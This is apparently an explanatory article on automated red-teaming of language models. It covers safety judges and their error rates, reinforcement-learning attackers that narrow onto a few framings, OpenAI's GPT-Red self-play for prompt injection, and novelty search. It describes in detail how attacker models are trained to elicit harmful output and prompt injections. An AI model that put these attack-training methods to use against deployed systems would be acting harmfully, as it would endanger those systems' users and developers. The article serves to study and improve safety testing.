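# Learned safety judges and diversity-seeking search in automated red-teaming

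## What automated red-teaming is and where a judge enters it

Red-teaming an AI model means attacking it to find the inputs that make it produce harmful output, before somebody hostile finds them. In automated red-teaming, software does most of the attacking. The model under test is the *target model*, and the model or program that writes test inputs for it is the *attacker*. The attacker writes an input, the target model answers, and usually a *judge* decides whether the answer is harmful. A judge is a learned model that labels an output as safe or unsafe or gives it a score in between. The verdict goes into a report, and in many systems it also goes back to the attacker and shapes the next input. This loop can run hundreds of thousands of times without anyone reading an answer, so the results depend heavily on the judge's accuracy.

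### Why people automated it

The usual starting point is *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), by Perez, Huang and colleagues, who worked mostly at DeepMind. Their motivating example was Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. According to the paper, Microsoft withdrew Tay within 16 hours, after users provoked it into posting racist and sexual tweets. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked one. Paying people to write test questions by hand does find failures, but the expense limits how many questions they write and how varied those questions are.

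Perez and colleagues had one language model write questions, put them to a 280-billion-parameter chatbot, and used a classifier for offensive language to find tens of thousands of offensive replies. To see whether this added anything to human effort, they listed the 100 noun phrases most often associated with offensive replies. Of these, 37 did not appear in an existing dataset of human attempts to provoke chatbots. The human questions were themselves offensive far more often than the generated ones, which suggests that human and automated testing try different kinds of questions. Perez and colleagues presented the method as a complement to manual testing and did not claim that it would find every problem.

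Developers in 2026 run automated red-teaming as a routine part of a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that attacker models wrote a fixed set of test prompts, other attackers adapted over several turns of conversation, and OpenAI also trained the model against an automated attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 bases part of its alignment assessment on an automated behavioural audit.

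### Steering and scoring

A judge can do two jobs in this loop. A *steering judge* gives scores that decide where the search goes next. For example, an attacker might write ten variants of an input, keep the one whose answer gets the highest harm score, and write ten more from that one. A *scoring judge* labels the answers after the search ends, to measure how many were really harmful for the report. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formally defines both roles. One judge is part of the attack method and the other determines success at the end, but they may be the same model.

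Attacks are often scored by the same model or metric that was used to produce them, or by a closely related one. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes an agent from the security firm Dreadnode that ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours and reported an 85% success rate. Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5 served as both attacker and judge, partly because models with heavier safety training sometimes refused to write the attacks. The 85% figure therefore comes from the attacking model's scoring of its own attacks. In *HarmBench*, a benchmark for comparing attack methods, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found several earlier papers that reported results on the same metric their method had optimised. They recommend a held-out classifier that the search never had access to.

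There is some evidence that using the same judge to pick answers and to score the final result can be fairly harmless. When Chouldechova and colleagues re-ran a published attack with a separate scorer picking the best answer, the success rate was only modestly lower than when the final judge picked it. But the attack's developers had trained the scorer in the same way as the judge, on different data from the same distribution, so the two probably made similar mistakes. I therefore think the comparison is a weak test of independence.

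Automated red-teaming needs a way to judge which outputs are harmful even when the attacker doesn't steer on harm. Such an attacker can sample inputs blindly or run a *diversity-seeking search*, which rewards inputs or outputs for differing from those already found. In their simplest experiment, Perez and colleagues sampled half a million questions with no feedback to the attacker, and they still needed a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. People could label the replies instead, but at thirty seconds each, this would take one person about two working years. People are also imperfect judges. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) notes that as models become more capable, a person has to know more to judge the risk of an output correctly.

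If the judge only scores answers, its errors corrupt the labels, but the answers are saved and a better judge or a human can relabel them. If the judge steers the attacker, its errors also affect which inputs the attacker writes. A judge may have a *blind spot*, a kind of harmful output that it consistently passes as safe. An attacker steered by such a judge gets no reward for eliciting that kind of output and moves elsewhere, and relabelling cannot recover answers that the target model never gave. The benefit of steering is that it concentrates attempts where failures are common, whereas in unguided sampling most attempts produce harmless replies.

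Perez and colleagues already considered missed harms worse than false alarms. A judge that raises too many false alarms is still useful because other classifiers or people can check the candidates it flags, but whole groups of failures stay hidden when a judge misses harms. Lowering the score at which the judge raises a flag reduces missed harms but increases false alarms.

### Counting a judge's errors

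Four numbers describe how far to trust a verdict, and a table shows them most clearly. Suppose a target model has produced 1,000 outputs, of which 50 (a number made up for this example) are truly harmful, and the judge flags 90% of the harmful outputs and 30% of the harmless ones. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of language-model tools for security testing, reports roughly these two rates for the simple pattern-matching scorers that come with most red-teaming software.

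| | Flagged as harmful | Passed as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Truly harmless | 285 | 665 | 950 |
| Total | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

- The *base rate* is the share of outputs that are truly harmful before any judge looks at them: 50 of 1,000, or 5%.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of truly harmful outputs that the judge flags: 45 of 50, or 90%.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless outputs that the judge flags: 285 of 950, or 30%.
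- *Precision* is the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful: 45 of 330, or about 14%.

So a judge that catches nine harms in ten can still produce a pile of findings in which six out of seven are false. The reason is that harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by 19 to 1, and a modest error rate on a large group outweighs a good hit rate on a small one. Bayes' rule gives the general relation:

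precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

*Agentic Security* expresses this as odds. A flag from the judge multiplies the odds that an output is harmful by the judge's sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate, a ratio of 3 here. Odds of 1 to 19 become 3 to 19, which matches the 45 against 285 in the table.

Precision therefore depends on the base rate of harmful outputs as well as on the judge. If 500 of the 1,000 outputs had been harmful, the same judge would have flagged 450 of them along with 150 harmless ones, for a precision of 75%. The attacker affects precision as much as the target model does, because a more effective attacker raises the base rate.

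The table also shows how the judge's errors inflate the reported success rate. The judge flags 330 outputs, so a report that relied on it would give a success rate of 33% when the true rate is 5%. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected reported rate as sensitivity times the true rate, plus the false-positive rate times one minus the true rate. They use this formula to show how badly overall accuracy can mislead. In their example, attacks succeed exactly half the time against each of two target models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But the judge makes a different mix of errors on each model, so the reported rates are 60% and 46%, and one model wrongly appears clearly safer than the other.

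All of this assumes that somebody knows which outputs are truly harmful. That requires a standard, and Chouldechova and colleagues complain that studies seldom write theirs down. The standards that are written down differ. Mazeika and colleagues count an attack as successful if the target model clearly tried to do the harmful thing, even if the malicious code it wrote does not work, because they want to measure safety training separately from skill. OpenAI scores responses in its multi-turn tests by whether they could meaningfully facilitate the harmful request. A broken script could therefore count as harmful under the first standard but not the second, so a sensitivity measured against one is weak evidence of the sensitivity against the other.

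### Success rate and coverage

Most studies report the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that the scoring judge, or a human, calls harmful. Many papers instead count goals, and call a goal achieved if any of its tries succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison in which one method scored 89% with 392 sampled responses per goal and its rival scored 31% with one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try yields at least one success 98% of the time, so the two percentages measure different things. Counting by goal is legitimate when the number of attempts is explicit, as in OpenAI's multi-turn results for GPT-6 Astra, which give the share of cases in which the model resisted all *n* attempts, as a function of *n*.

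However one counts, a success rate says nothing about how many different things are wrong with the target model. For that one needs the idea of a *failure mode*, a group of inputs that produce harm for the same underlying reason. When Perez and colleagues clustered the questions that had drawn offensive replies, one cluster consisted of questions with a dubious premise, which the chatbot went along with where it should have objected. The wording varied but the weakness was plausibly one and the same, and so was the suggested repair, more training examples in which a speaker rejects a premise. (They clustered by the words in the questions, which is only a proxy for the reason behind the failure.)

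*Coverage* is the share of a stated set of failure modes, categories or cells in which the search has found a failure. For example, suppose two attackers each get 100 attempts at a target model with ten failure modes. The first finds one failure mode and sends 100 rewordings of the same question, 90 of which get harmful answers. Its attack success rate is 90% and its coverage is one in ten. The second spreads its attempts evenly over all ten and gets two harmful answers in each of eight, for a success rate of 16% and coverage of eight in ten. A developer who fixes everything the first attacker found still has nine failure modes left.

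The example is simplified, but automated attackers show the same tendency in practice. In the 2022 experiments, an attacker trained with a reward mostly settled on one pattern of question. Two years later, OpenAI wrote that automated attackers in general often repeat strategies already known to work or produce novel attacks that fail.

Coverage is defined against a stated set of failure modes, but nobody has a complete list of them for a real model, so researchers use lists of things they can name. HarmBench lists 510 harmful behaviours in seven subject categories because, as Mazeika and colleagues argue, a method that succeeds on only a few behaviours may be less useful in practice. However, behaviours don't match failure modes one to one, since a single weakness might account for success on fifty behaviours, and several unrelated weaknesses might lead to the same behaviour. High coverage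 of a list of behaviours therefore may not mean high coverage of the model's failure modes.

### Kinds of judge

*Refusal-phrase matching* takes the least computation of any way to get a verdict, and it uses no learned model. It searches the answer for stock phrases of refusal and counts an attack as successful if it finds none; related scorers look for the openings typical of a compliant answer. *Agentic Security* describes a test harness that reported many successes, but when people read the answers, most turned out to be proper refusals that quoted the harmful phrase back. Mazeika and colleagues found that the success rate under this kind of matching can shift by up to 30% with the length of answer the tester allows, a setting that earlier papers had not standardised.

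Other rules *check for a concrete event*. Perez and colleagues looked for leaked training data by testing whether a reply shared 13 consecutive words with a training document, and HarmBench detects copyrighted text by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of a passage. With agents, which act through tools, the check can look at the environment itself, as in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), where an attack on a vending-machine agent aimed to change a price or cancel an order. Such checks leave little doubt about whether the event happened, but they may not settle whether it was harmful. A pattern search by Perez and colleagues found 825 distinct strings formatted like US Social Security numbers, of which 32 occurred in the training data, and 31 of those appeared to be fake. Many harms, such as bad advice, also involve no event to check for.

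Testers need a learned judge for those. A *trained classifier* is a model fitted to labelled examples of safe and unsafe output. Perez and colleagues found that classifiers did poorly when they ignored the earlier conversation, and then fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter model on conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B for HarmBench. They also tested other classifiers on three awkward kinds of answer: ones that begin with a refusal and then comply, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful text unrelated to the request. Many classifiers from earlier papers were not robust on these. A classifier is also limited to the harms in its training data, so one for hate speech will not detect misinformation, as Perez and colleagues point out.

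The alternative is a *prompted language model with a rubric*. The tester gives a general-purpose model the request, the answer and a written standard, and asks for a verdict. Much of the appeal is that the tester can change the standard by editing a paragraph, whereas a classifier would need new labelled data. But Mazeika and colleagues warn that a judge built on a company's closed model can change without notice or disappear within a year, which would make past results hard to reproduce. The judge's errors can also depend on which model produced the answer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a GPT-4 judge frequently marked one safe behavior of Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake it rarely made with other models.

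Testers can also combine several kinds of signal. In 2024, OpenAI trained an attacker on the sum of its moderation models' verdicts, rule-based rewards written for the specific harm, and a bonus for differing from past attacks.

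## Search rewarded by a judge's verdict

A steering judge influences a search most when its scores train the attacker, usually through reinforcement learning. The attacker starts as an ordinary language model and writes inputs in batches, usually several for each harmful goal. Each input's reward is the steering judge's score for the answer it drew. After each batch, an optimiser adjusts the attacker's weights to make high-reward inputs more probable and low-reward inputs less so, and the attacker writes the next batch with the new weights.

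This procedure does not reward the attacker for finding a second way to break the target model. *Active Attacks*, a 2026 paper on training attackers, reports that even reinforcement-learning methods designed for variety often settle on a few kinds of input, because finding some high-scoring inputs discourages exploration elsewhere.

### Why a small penalty narrows the attacker

Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, partly to stop the attacker from writing the same high-scoring input forever. Let π₀(x) be the probability that the starting model writes input x, π(x) the probability that the trained attacker writes it, and r(x) the average score of the target model's answers to it. Training then maximises

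J(π) = (average of r(x) over the attacker's inputs) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the attacker's inputs. It is zero when the attacker still behaves like the starting model and grows as the attacker produces more of the inputs that the starting model rarely wrote. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

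This objective has an exact optimum, which takes only a few lines to derive. Putting both terms under one sum gives J(π) = Σ π(x)·[r(x) − β log(π(x)/π₀(x))]. Now let π*(x) = π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z, and substituting this into the sum leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

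The first term doesn't depend on the attacker. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so the best possible attacker is

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

In words, training multiplies the starting probability of each input by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Between two inputs, the factor in favour of the better one is exp(score difference ÷ β), so a small β turns a slight advantage into near-total dominance. Suppose that inputs of kind A score 0.9 on average and inputs of kind B score 0.8, and that the starting model writes B nine times as often as A. (The numbers are invented.)

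| β | Factor in favour of A | Share of A at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 94% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 99.96% |

In the last row, attempts of kind B still draw harmful answers four times in five, but the attacker makes one only about once in 2,400 attempts. If B exposes a different failure mode, the search now rarely tests for it.

A large β, however, makes rare failures hard to reach. When scores run from 0 to 1, no input's probability can rise by more than a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. An input that the starting model writes once in a billion tries would still appear less than once in 45,000. Lowering β makes such failures easier to reach but reduces variety among the common ones.

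The formula describes the result of perfect training, in which two inputs with equal scores keep their original proportions. In theory, an attacker could therefore retain many equally good attacks. But real training uses a limited sample and may reinforce whichever kind of successful attack appears first.

### The 2022 experiment

Perez and colleagues trained an attacker with this kind of penalty in 2022. Their reward was −log(1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability that the chatbot's reply is offensive. This reward has no upper limit, and raising p from 90% to 99% increases it as much as raising p from zero to 90%. They weighted the penalty by α and the reward by 1 − α, which corresponds to β = α/(1 − α). If the formula held exactly, raising p from 90% to 99% would multiply an input's probability by about 32 at α = 0.4 and by about 215 at α = 0.3.

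At α = 0.4, the attacker's questions were about as varied and as effective as those written by paid human adversaries. At α = 0.3, they drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, against 3.7% for the untrained attacker, but 78% of the questions contained the same word because the attacker had settled on variants of one hypothetical question. The same classifier supplied the reward and counted the offensive replies, so some of the 40% may be classification errors. The chatbot was a 2021 model that followed a written prompt, so the success rate is of historical interest only, but the loss of variety has recurred with much newer models.

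In the same paper, Perez and colleagues also used exponential weighting to choose example questions for the attacker's prompt. They sampled these from the untrained attacker's output with probability proportional to exp(p/T), where T = 0.1. This weighting has the same form as the optimum above, but the method does not change the attacker's weights. The attacker's new questions were more effective and about as varied as before.

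### Learning from a group of attempts

To judge whether a score is good, a training algorithm needs an expected score to compare it with. The 2022 attacker used a second network to predict one. Many recent attackers use *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) instead, in which the attacker writes a group of attempts at the same goal and the group's own average serves as the expectation. Each attempt gets an *advantage*:

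advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The optimiser makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on a group of 16 attempts and eight succeed, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If only one succeeds, its advantage is +3.9 and each failure's is −0.26, so the optimiser strongly reinforces a lone success.

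If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the group contributes nothing to the update apart from the drift penalty. The attacker learns neither what to repeat nor which attempt came closest. (A group in which all 16 succeed is equally uninformative.)

This makes very rare failures hard to reach. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of 16 contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. That is 15% when p is one in a hundred and 0.16% when it is one in ten thousand. At one in a million, only about one group in 62,500 gives the attacker anything to learn from. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, generated 36,864 attempts in each training run, and a run of that size has a 96% chance of never including a one-in-a-million success. The effect was visible even where failures were much more common.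 Early in Tava's runs, about 4% of attempts succeeded and only 39% of groups carried any signal. By the end, about 40% of attempts succeeded and about 89% of groups carried a signal.

A graded score helps because it can rank attempts that all fail. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to rate each answer from 0 to 10 on how well it matched the harmful goal (a), how harmful its content was (c) and how detailed it was (d). The reward was a·(c + d)/200. Suppose 15 answers are flat refusals with a reward of 0, and one engages slightly with the request, scoring a = 5, c = 1 and d = 3 for a reward of 0.1. A yes-or-no judge might well label all 16 safe. With the graded score, the answer that engaged gets an advantage of +3.9, the same as a complete success would have got in its place, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

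Bullwinkel and colleagues also scored the attacker's messages for staying on the goal and following the assigned approach, which gives some training signal even when every answer scores zero. Training raised the success rate of one of their attackers, a model that reasons before it writes, from 0% to 79% on one list of harmful goals and from 0.5% to 71% on another. They did not train a comparison version on yes-or-no verdicts, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from using graded scores.

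Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, instead derive the reward from comparing answers in pairs, which they argue gives more robust supervision than scoring each answer alone. When two attempts both fail, a judge that compares them can still identify which came closer, giving the search a direction that two "no" verdicts would not.

A graded score helps only if the attacker can find near misses. If the target model either refuses outright or fails completely, the graded score gives no more guidance than a yes-or-no one until the first success. The score can also mislead the attacker. Under the formula of Bullwinkel and colleagues, a harmless answer can still earn 0.5 if it is on topic and fully detailed, and an attacker may learn to exploit such errors.

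### Two studies of lost variety

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft used their method, AdvGRPO, to train attackers both alone and alongside a target model that learned to resist them. Their strongest attacker, built on the open model Qwen2.5-14B, held conversations of up to five turns with GPT-4.1. It succeeded on 90% of the held-out goals from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, and on 91% of those from HarmBench. The same model without this training succeeded on 59% and 60%. GPT-4.1 was both the target model and the steering judge during training, but the HarmBench classifier scored the results, so the measured gains don't depend only on the steering judge's verdicts.

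The attacker had nevertheless become repetitive. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained three versions for 200 steps each, one as a baseline and two with methods that keep the attacker's choice of words less predictable. They then sampled eight attacks per goal and read them. The first method, a bonus for unpredictability, raised the average distance between attacks from 0.30 to 0.34 but cut the success rate from 84% to 73%. The second changed neither figure. With either method, the attacks still used a narrow set of framings, and the bonus mostly varied their surface details. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the reward itself causes the narrowing, because it favours any framing that works reliably and gives the attacker no incentive to try another. That explanation agrees with the formula above. However, the comparison did not include the untrained attacker, so it doesn't show how much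 variety training had removed.

Tava, also at Microsoft, tried to reproduce the effect and measure its size. The attacker was again Qwen2.5-14B, and the target was Phi-4-mini, a smaller Microsoft model. The reward was a yes or no from the HarmBench classifier, and the penalty weight was only 0.005. In each round, the attacker was updated twice, each time on 16 attacks for each of 96 AdvBench goals. The target model was then updated once to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answers it had just given. There were three runs of 12 rounds, each with a different random seed.

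To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other AdvBench goals. A separate model turned each attack into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and Tava averaged the distances between attacks on the same goal. It then divided this average by the untrained attacker's average to get the share of the original variety that remained. A run counted as having lost variety if this share and its whole 95% confidence interval were below 0.75 while the attacker remained effective. Success in the table below is the share of goals on which the first attack worked against the original, untrained target model.

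| Run | Spread, round 4 | Spread, round 8 | Spread, round 12 | Round 12, adjusted for length | Success, before → round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 4% → 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0% → 58% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0% → 77% |

All three runs first met the criterion at round 12. Variety fell unevenly. In the first run, the spread rose to 1.41 times its starting value after one update and stayed above the starting value for eight updates. In the second, it reached 1.66 times its starting value after two updates. Anyone who checked those runs that early would have concluded that training makes attacks more varied.

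The 37–39% loss is less certain than the close agreement of the runs suggests. Budget was one reason for stopping, but Tava made the decision after the measurements at update 22 had put all three intervals below 0.75. The measure fluctuates (in the first run it recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates), so stopping after a low reading can exaggerate the loss. Tava acknowledges this and treats the intervals as descriptive.

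The attacks also grew longer during training, and longer texts tend to sit closer together in the embedding even when the attacker is untrained. The adjusted column corrects for this by comparing attacks of similar length. Its intervals all extend above 0.75, some only slightly, but stay below 1. We can therefore be fairly confident that variety fell in these runs, but less sure that it fell by more than a quarter.

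The HarmBench classifier both supplied the reward and scored the results, and no human audited its verdicts. The rise in success therefore shows only that the classifier labeled more attacks successful, and Tava acknowledges that how the classifier judges attacks may have influenced which strategies won. The measurement of spread is less affected because it uses the text of all the attacks, whether or not they succeeded.

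The loss of spread also does not directly indicate how many strategies were lost. Tava sorted successful attacks into seven broad families. By the last update, the first and third runs had lost almost the same amount of spread, but one family accounted for 79% of successes in the first run and 32% in the third, where three other families each accounted for more than 15%.

The two studies make it unlikely that yes-or-no rewards alone caused the narrowing, because the AdvGRPO attackers narrowed under graded rewards and with a penalty weight 20 times as large. They don't isolate the cause, since Tava had no comparison run with a fixed target model or a different reward. Both studies also come from one company and use the same attacker model.

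### GPT-Red and training against many target models

OpenAI's GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, applies reward training on a far larger scale. It mainly looks for *prompt injections*, which are planted instructions that divert a model from what its developer or user wanted. A direct injection is in a message to the model, and an indirect one is in material the model reads while working, such as an email or web page.

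GPT-Red learned by *self-play*, in which the attacker and the models it attacks train at the same time. According to OpenAI's paper, each round begins with a task, a target model, a harmful goal and one place where the attacker may insert text. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the target model, sees the result and revises. Often it also sees the probability the target model assigned to each word, which can reveal progress before any attempt succeeds. When the attacker submits a final version, automatic checks give zero reward to attacks that break the rules, for example by altering something a real adversary couldn't reach. The target model then continues its task. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the target model earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the task.

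OpenAI uses different tests of success for different kinds of attack. For direct injections, programs check whether the target model broke a stated rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and a language model checks some of the rules that programs can't. For requests that the target model should refuse, a rubric scores the answer by how close it comes to a maximally harmful one. The paper is less specific about indirect injections, where the attacker earns its reward for achieving its assigned goal within the rules. GPT-Red therefore relies less on a learned judge than the attackers in the Microsoft studies did.

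Even with events checked by program, OpenAI found that the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies in preliminary runs with a single target model. Adding many target models, each robust to different attacks, encouraged it to probe for each model's particular weakness. This fits the formula, since the same input scores differently on each target model, so each has a different optimum. To demonstrate this, OpenAI trained an attacker against nine fixed models and replayed the attacks found on each against the other eight, and many did not transfer. However, the paper gives no figures for the collapse, and its claim that GPT-Red's attacks are diverse is based largely on people reading them, so nobody can compare their variety with that of attacks from Tava's attackers.

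OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, on a copy of the test arena from a public prompt-injection competition. Training does not explain the whole gap, because GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it could try drafts on the target model. OpenAI also cautions that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tries.

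### Reading a low failure rate

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. GPT-Red could break nearly every earlier model it attacked, so this low rate is good evidence that the training worked against GPT-Red's attacks. One type of direct injection, discovered by an early version of GPT-Red, succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

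It is much weaker evidence about other attacks. In OpenAI's own paper, GPT-5.6 fails just under 4% of the time when GPT-Red attacks it with indirect injections in the competition scenarios. On sets that OpenAI held out of training, including GPT-Red's strongest indirect injections and entire categories of task, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time. OpenAI chose some of those attacks for their strength, so these rates are not estimates of everyday risk either. But the same model's failure rate ranges from one in 2,000 to nearly one in two, depending on the attack.

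*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) explains why a test against one attacker tends to overstate the target model's robustness. It sorts all attacks into classes and defines R_c as the share of scenarios in which the target model survives the best attacks of class c. An adversary needs only one class that works, so the relevant figure is the smallest R_c. A tester who tries only some of the classes gets the smallest R_c among those, which can be higher than the true minimum but never lower. An attacker that has narrowed to a few framings leaves most classes untried, and its success rate drops towards zero as soon as the target model learns to resist those few.

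Even an attacker that is free to try anything can miss many successful attacks. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently did not exhaust it. They also cite an experiment in which developers trained a target model on attacks produced by reward training, which clustered around two templates. The model's failure rate on an unseen family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

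## Search for variety without a judge

The trained attackers' inputs became less varied because the attackers learned to write more of what a judge scored highly. A tester can avoid this with *novelty search*, which ignores the judge's score and rewards an attempt only for differing from earlier ones. The method comes from evolutionary computation, in which programs improve through repeated small changes and selection. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued in *Abandoning Objectives* that novelty search sometimes reaches a goal more reliably than a search that aims for it.

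### The deceptive maze

Lehman and Stanley argue that a score rewards visible progress, while the steps that lead to a difficult goal may not look like progress. Their example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you must first push your fingers together, which seems to make things worse. They call such intermediate steps *stepping stones*. A problem is *deceptive* if following the score leads the search away from the stepping stones.

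To test this, they evolved small neural networks to drive a simulated robot through a maze with dead ends close to the goal. One version of the search favoured robots that finished near the goal. Another favoured robots that finished in unfamiliar places, using this score:

novelty(x) = [dist(x, n₁) + … + dist(x, n_k)] ÷ k

Here n₁ to n_k are the k robots that behaved most like robot x, among the current population and a permanent record of earlier robots that were unusual when they appeared. "Behaviour" meant only a robot's final position, and dist was the squared distance between two such positions. The novelty version used the goal only to check whether a robot had reached it. A third version selected robots at random.

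| Maze | Runs solved by novelty | By closeness to the goal | By random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average, while selecting for closeness to the goal needed 56,334. In the hard maze, selecting for closeness led robots into dead ends and worked no better than random selection.

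### Do language-model failures have this shape?

Lehman and Stanley designed the hard maze to be deceptive, so it isn't evidence of how often real problems are deceptive. Novelty search would have the same advantage in red-teaming only if the intermediate inputs on the way to a rare failure scored worse than inputs that don't lead to one. A target model that refuses everything creates a different problem, because every input gets the same score, which gives the attacker no direction but doesn't mislead it.

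Some evidence comes from *T-MAP* (2026), which attacked an agent built on GPT-5-mini in five tool environments, such as email and a file system. It sorted attacks into 64 cells, one for each pairing of eight kinds of risk with eight styles of attack. It then compared several ways of writing the next attempt. The counts in the table were calculated from the percentages.

| How the attacker wrote its attempts | Cells with a complete success | Distinct tool sequences among the successes |
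|---|---|---|
| One attempt per cell | 1.9% (about 1 of 64) | 1.2 |
| Repeated fresh attempts | 10.0% (about 6) | 6.0 |
| Refining the cell's own last attempt | 15.6% (about 10) | 9.2 |
| Adapting a high-scoring attempt from another cell | 32.5% (about 21) | 12.8 |
| The full method, which also analyses the agent's actions | 57.8% (about 37) | 21.8 |

Adapting an attempt from another cell did better on average than refining the cell's own, which suggests that useful stepping stones are often attempts at a different harm. But it did worse in two of the five environments. The borrowed attempts had also scored well in their original cells, so they weren't the low-scoring steps that the maze argument requires. The same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the attacks and judged them.

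Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, evolved prompts against Llama 3.1 8B, either in one population or in separate groups of similar prompts. The highest toxicity score was 0.73 with separate groups and 0.47 with one population, although the 95th percentiles were almost equal at 0.30 and 0.31. One would expect this if a single population gets stuck on a local peak. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only five runs of each kind, the same scorer guided the search and measured the results, and the paper elsewhere gives a maximum of 1.0.

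Work on other uses of language models supports the same conclusion. *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (2025) found many local peaks of similar height when models designed algorithms. On one task, most candidates scored badly, a few scored very well and almost none fell in between. In *SAGE* (2026), prompts for ordinary tasks clustered by strategy, and each strategy had its own range of accuracy. Small edits to a prompt would therefore tend to stay within one strategy.

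All this makes it plausible that harmful behaviour has many separate peaks, and that a search which climbs one will miss others. It doesn't show that a search must pass through low scores to reach a rare failure. An attacker that samples from a language model may not need a path at all, because the model has some probability of writing any input in one step, whereas the maze robots could only change a little at a time. A failure may therefore be very rare for such an attacker without being hidden behind a dead end.

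### What can vary

Novelty search depends heavily on how difference is defined. A coarse description of behavior can be good enough if it separates unlike behaviors. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its closeness to the goal, robots in quite different corridors counted as the same, and novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Dividing the maze into 16 squares and recording which one the robot ended in worked much better, though it took about three times as many trials as recording its exact position.

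For language models, at least five things can vary. The simplest to measure is *wording*, for example by the share of three-word sequences that are distinct:

lexical variety = number of different three-word sequences ÷ number of all three-word sequences

In Perez and colleagues' 2022 experiments, this figure was 70.5% for questions from the untrained attacker, 69.1% for human questions, and 23.3% for questions from the attacker trained with the weakest penalty. They also used Self-BLEU, which compares each question with its closest match in wording among 1,000 others. It gave the same ranking of their methods for the large attacker.

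*Meaning* is usually measured with embeddings. If e_u and e_v are the embeddings of inputs u and v, scaled to length one, Shelar and Desell define

distance(u, v) = (1 − e_u · e_v) ÷ 2

The product e_u · e_v is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings, so the distance is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions. Averaging this distance over all pairs gives a measure of spread like Tava's.

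*Topic* is a coarser measure of variety. After software sorts the inputs into topics, a tester can compute the effective number of topics, exp(H), where H = −Σ p_t log p_t and p_t is the share of inputs on topic t. The effective number is 10 when ten topics are equally common, but about 1.6 when one of them accounts for 91% of the inputs and the other nine for 1% each.

*Strategy* is the approach an attack takes, such as a false premise or a gradual build-up over several turns. It is probably closest to what a tester cares about, but somebody usually has to read the attacks to identify it. For agents, the sequence of tools they use is a partial substitute. *T-MAP* found between 1.2 and 21.8 distinct sequences depending on the method, while the average cosine similarity between prompts stayed between 0.47 and 0.52. Embeddings alone would have shown almost no difference between the methods.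 However, the table suggests that most of the increase in sequences comes from having more successes to count. Repeated fresh attempts produced about 94 distinct sequences per 100 successes, and the full method produced about 59.

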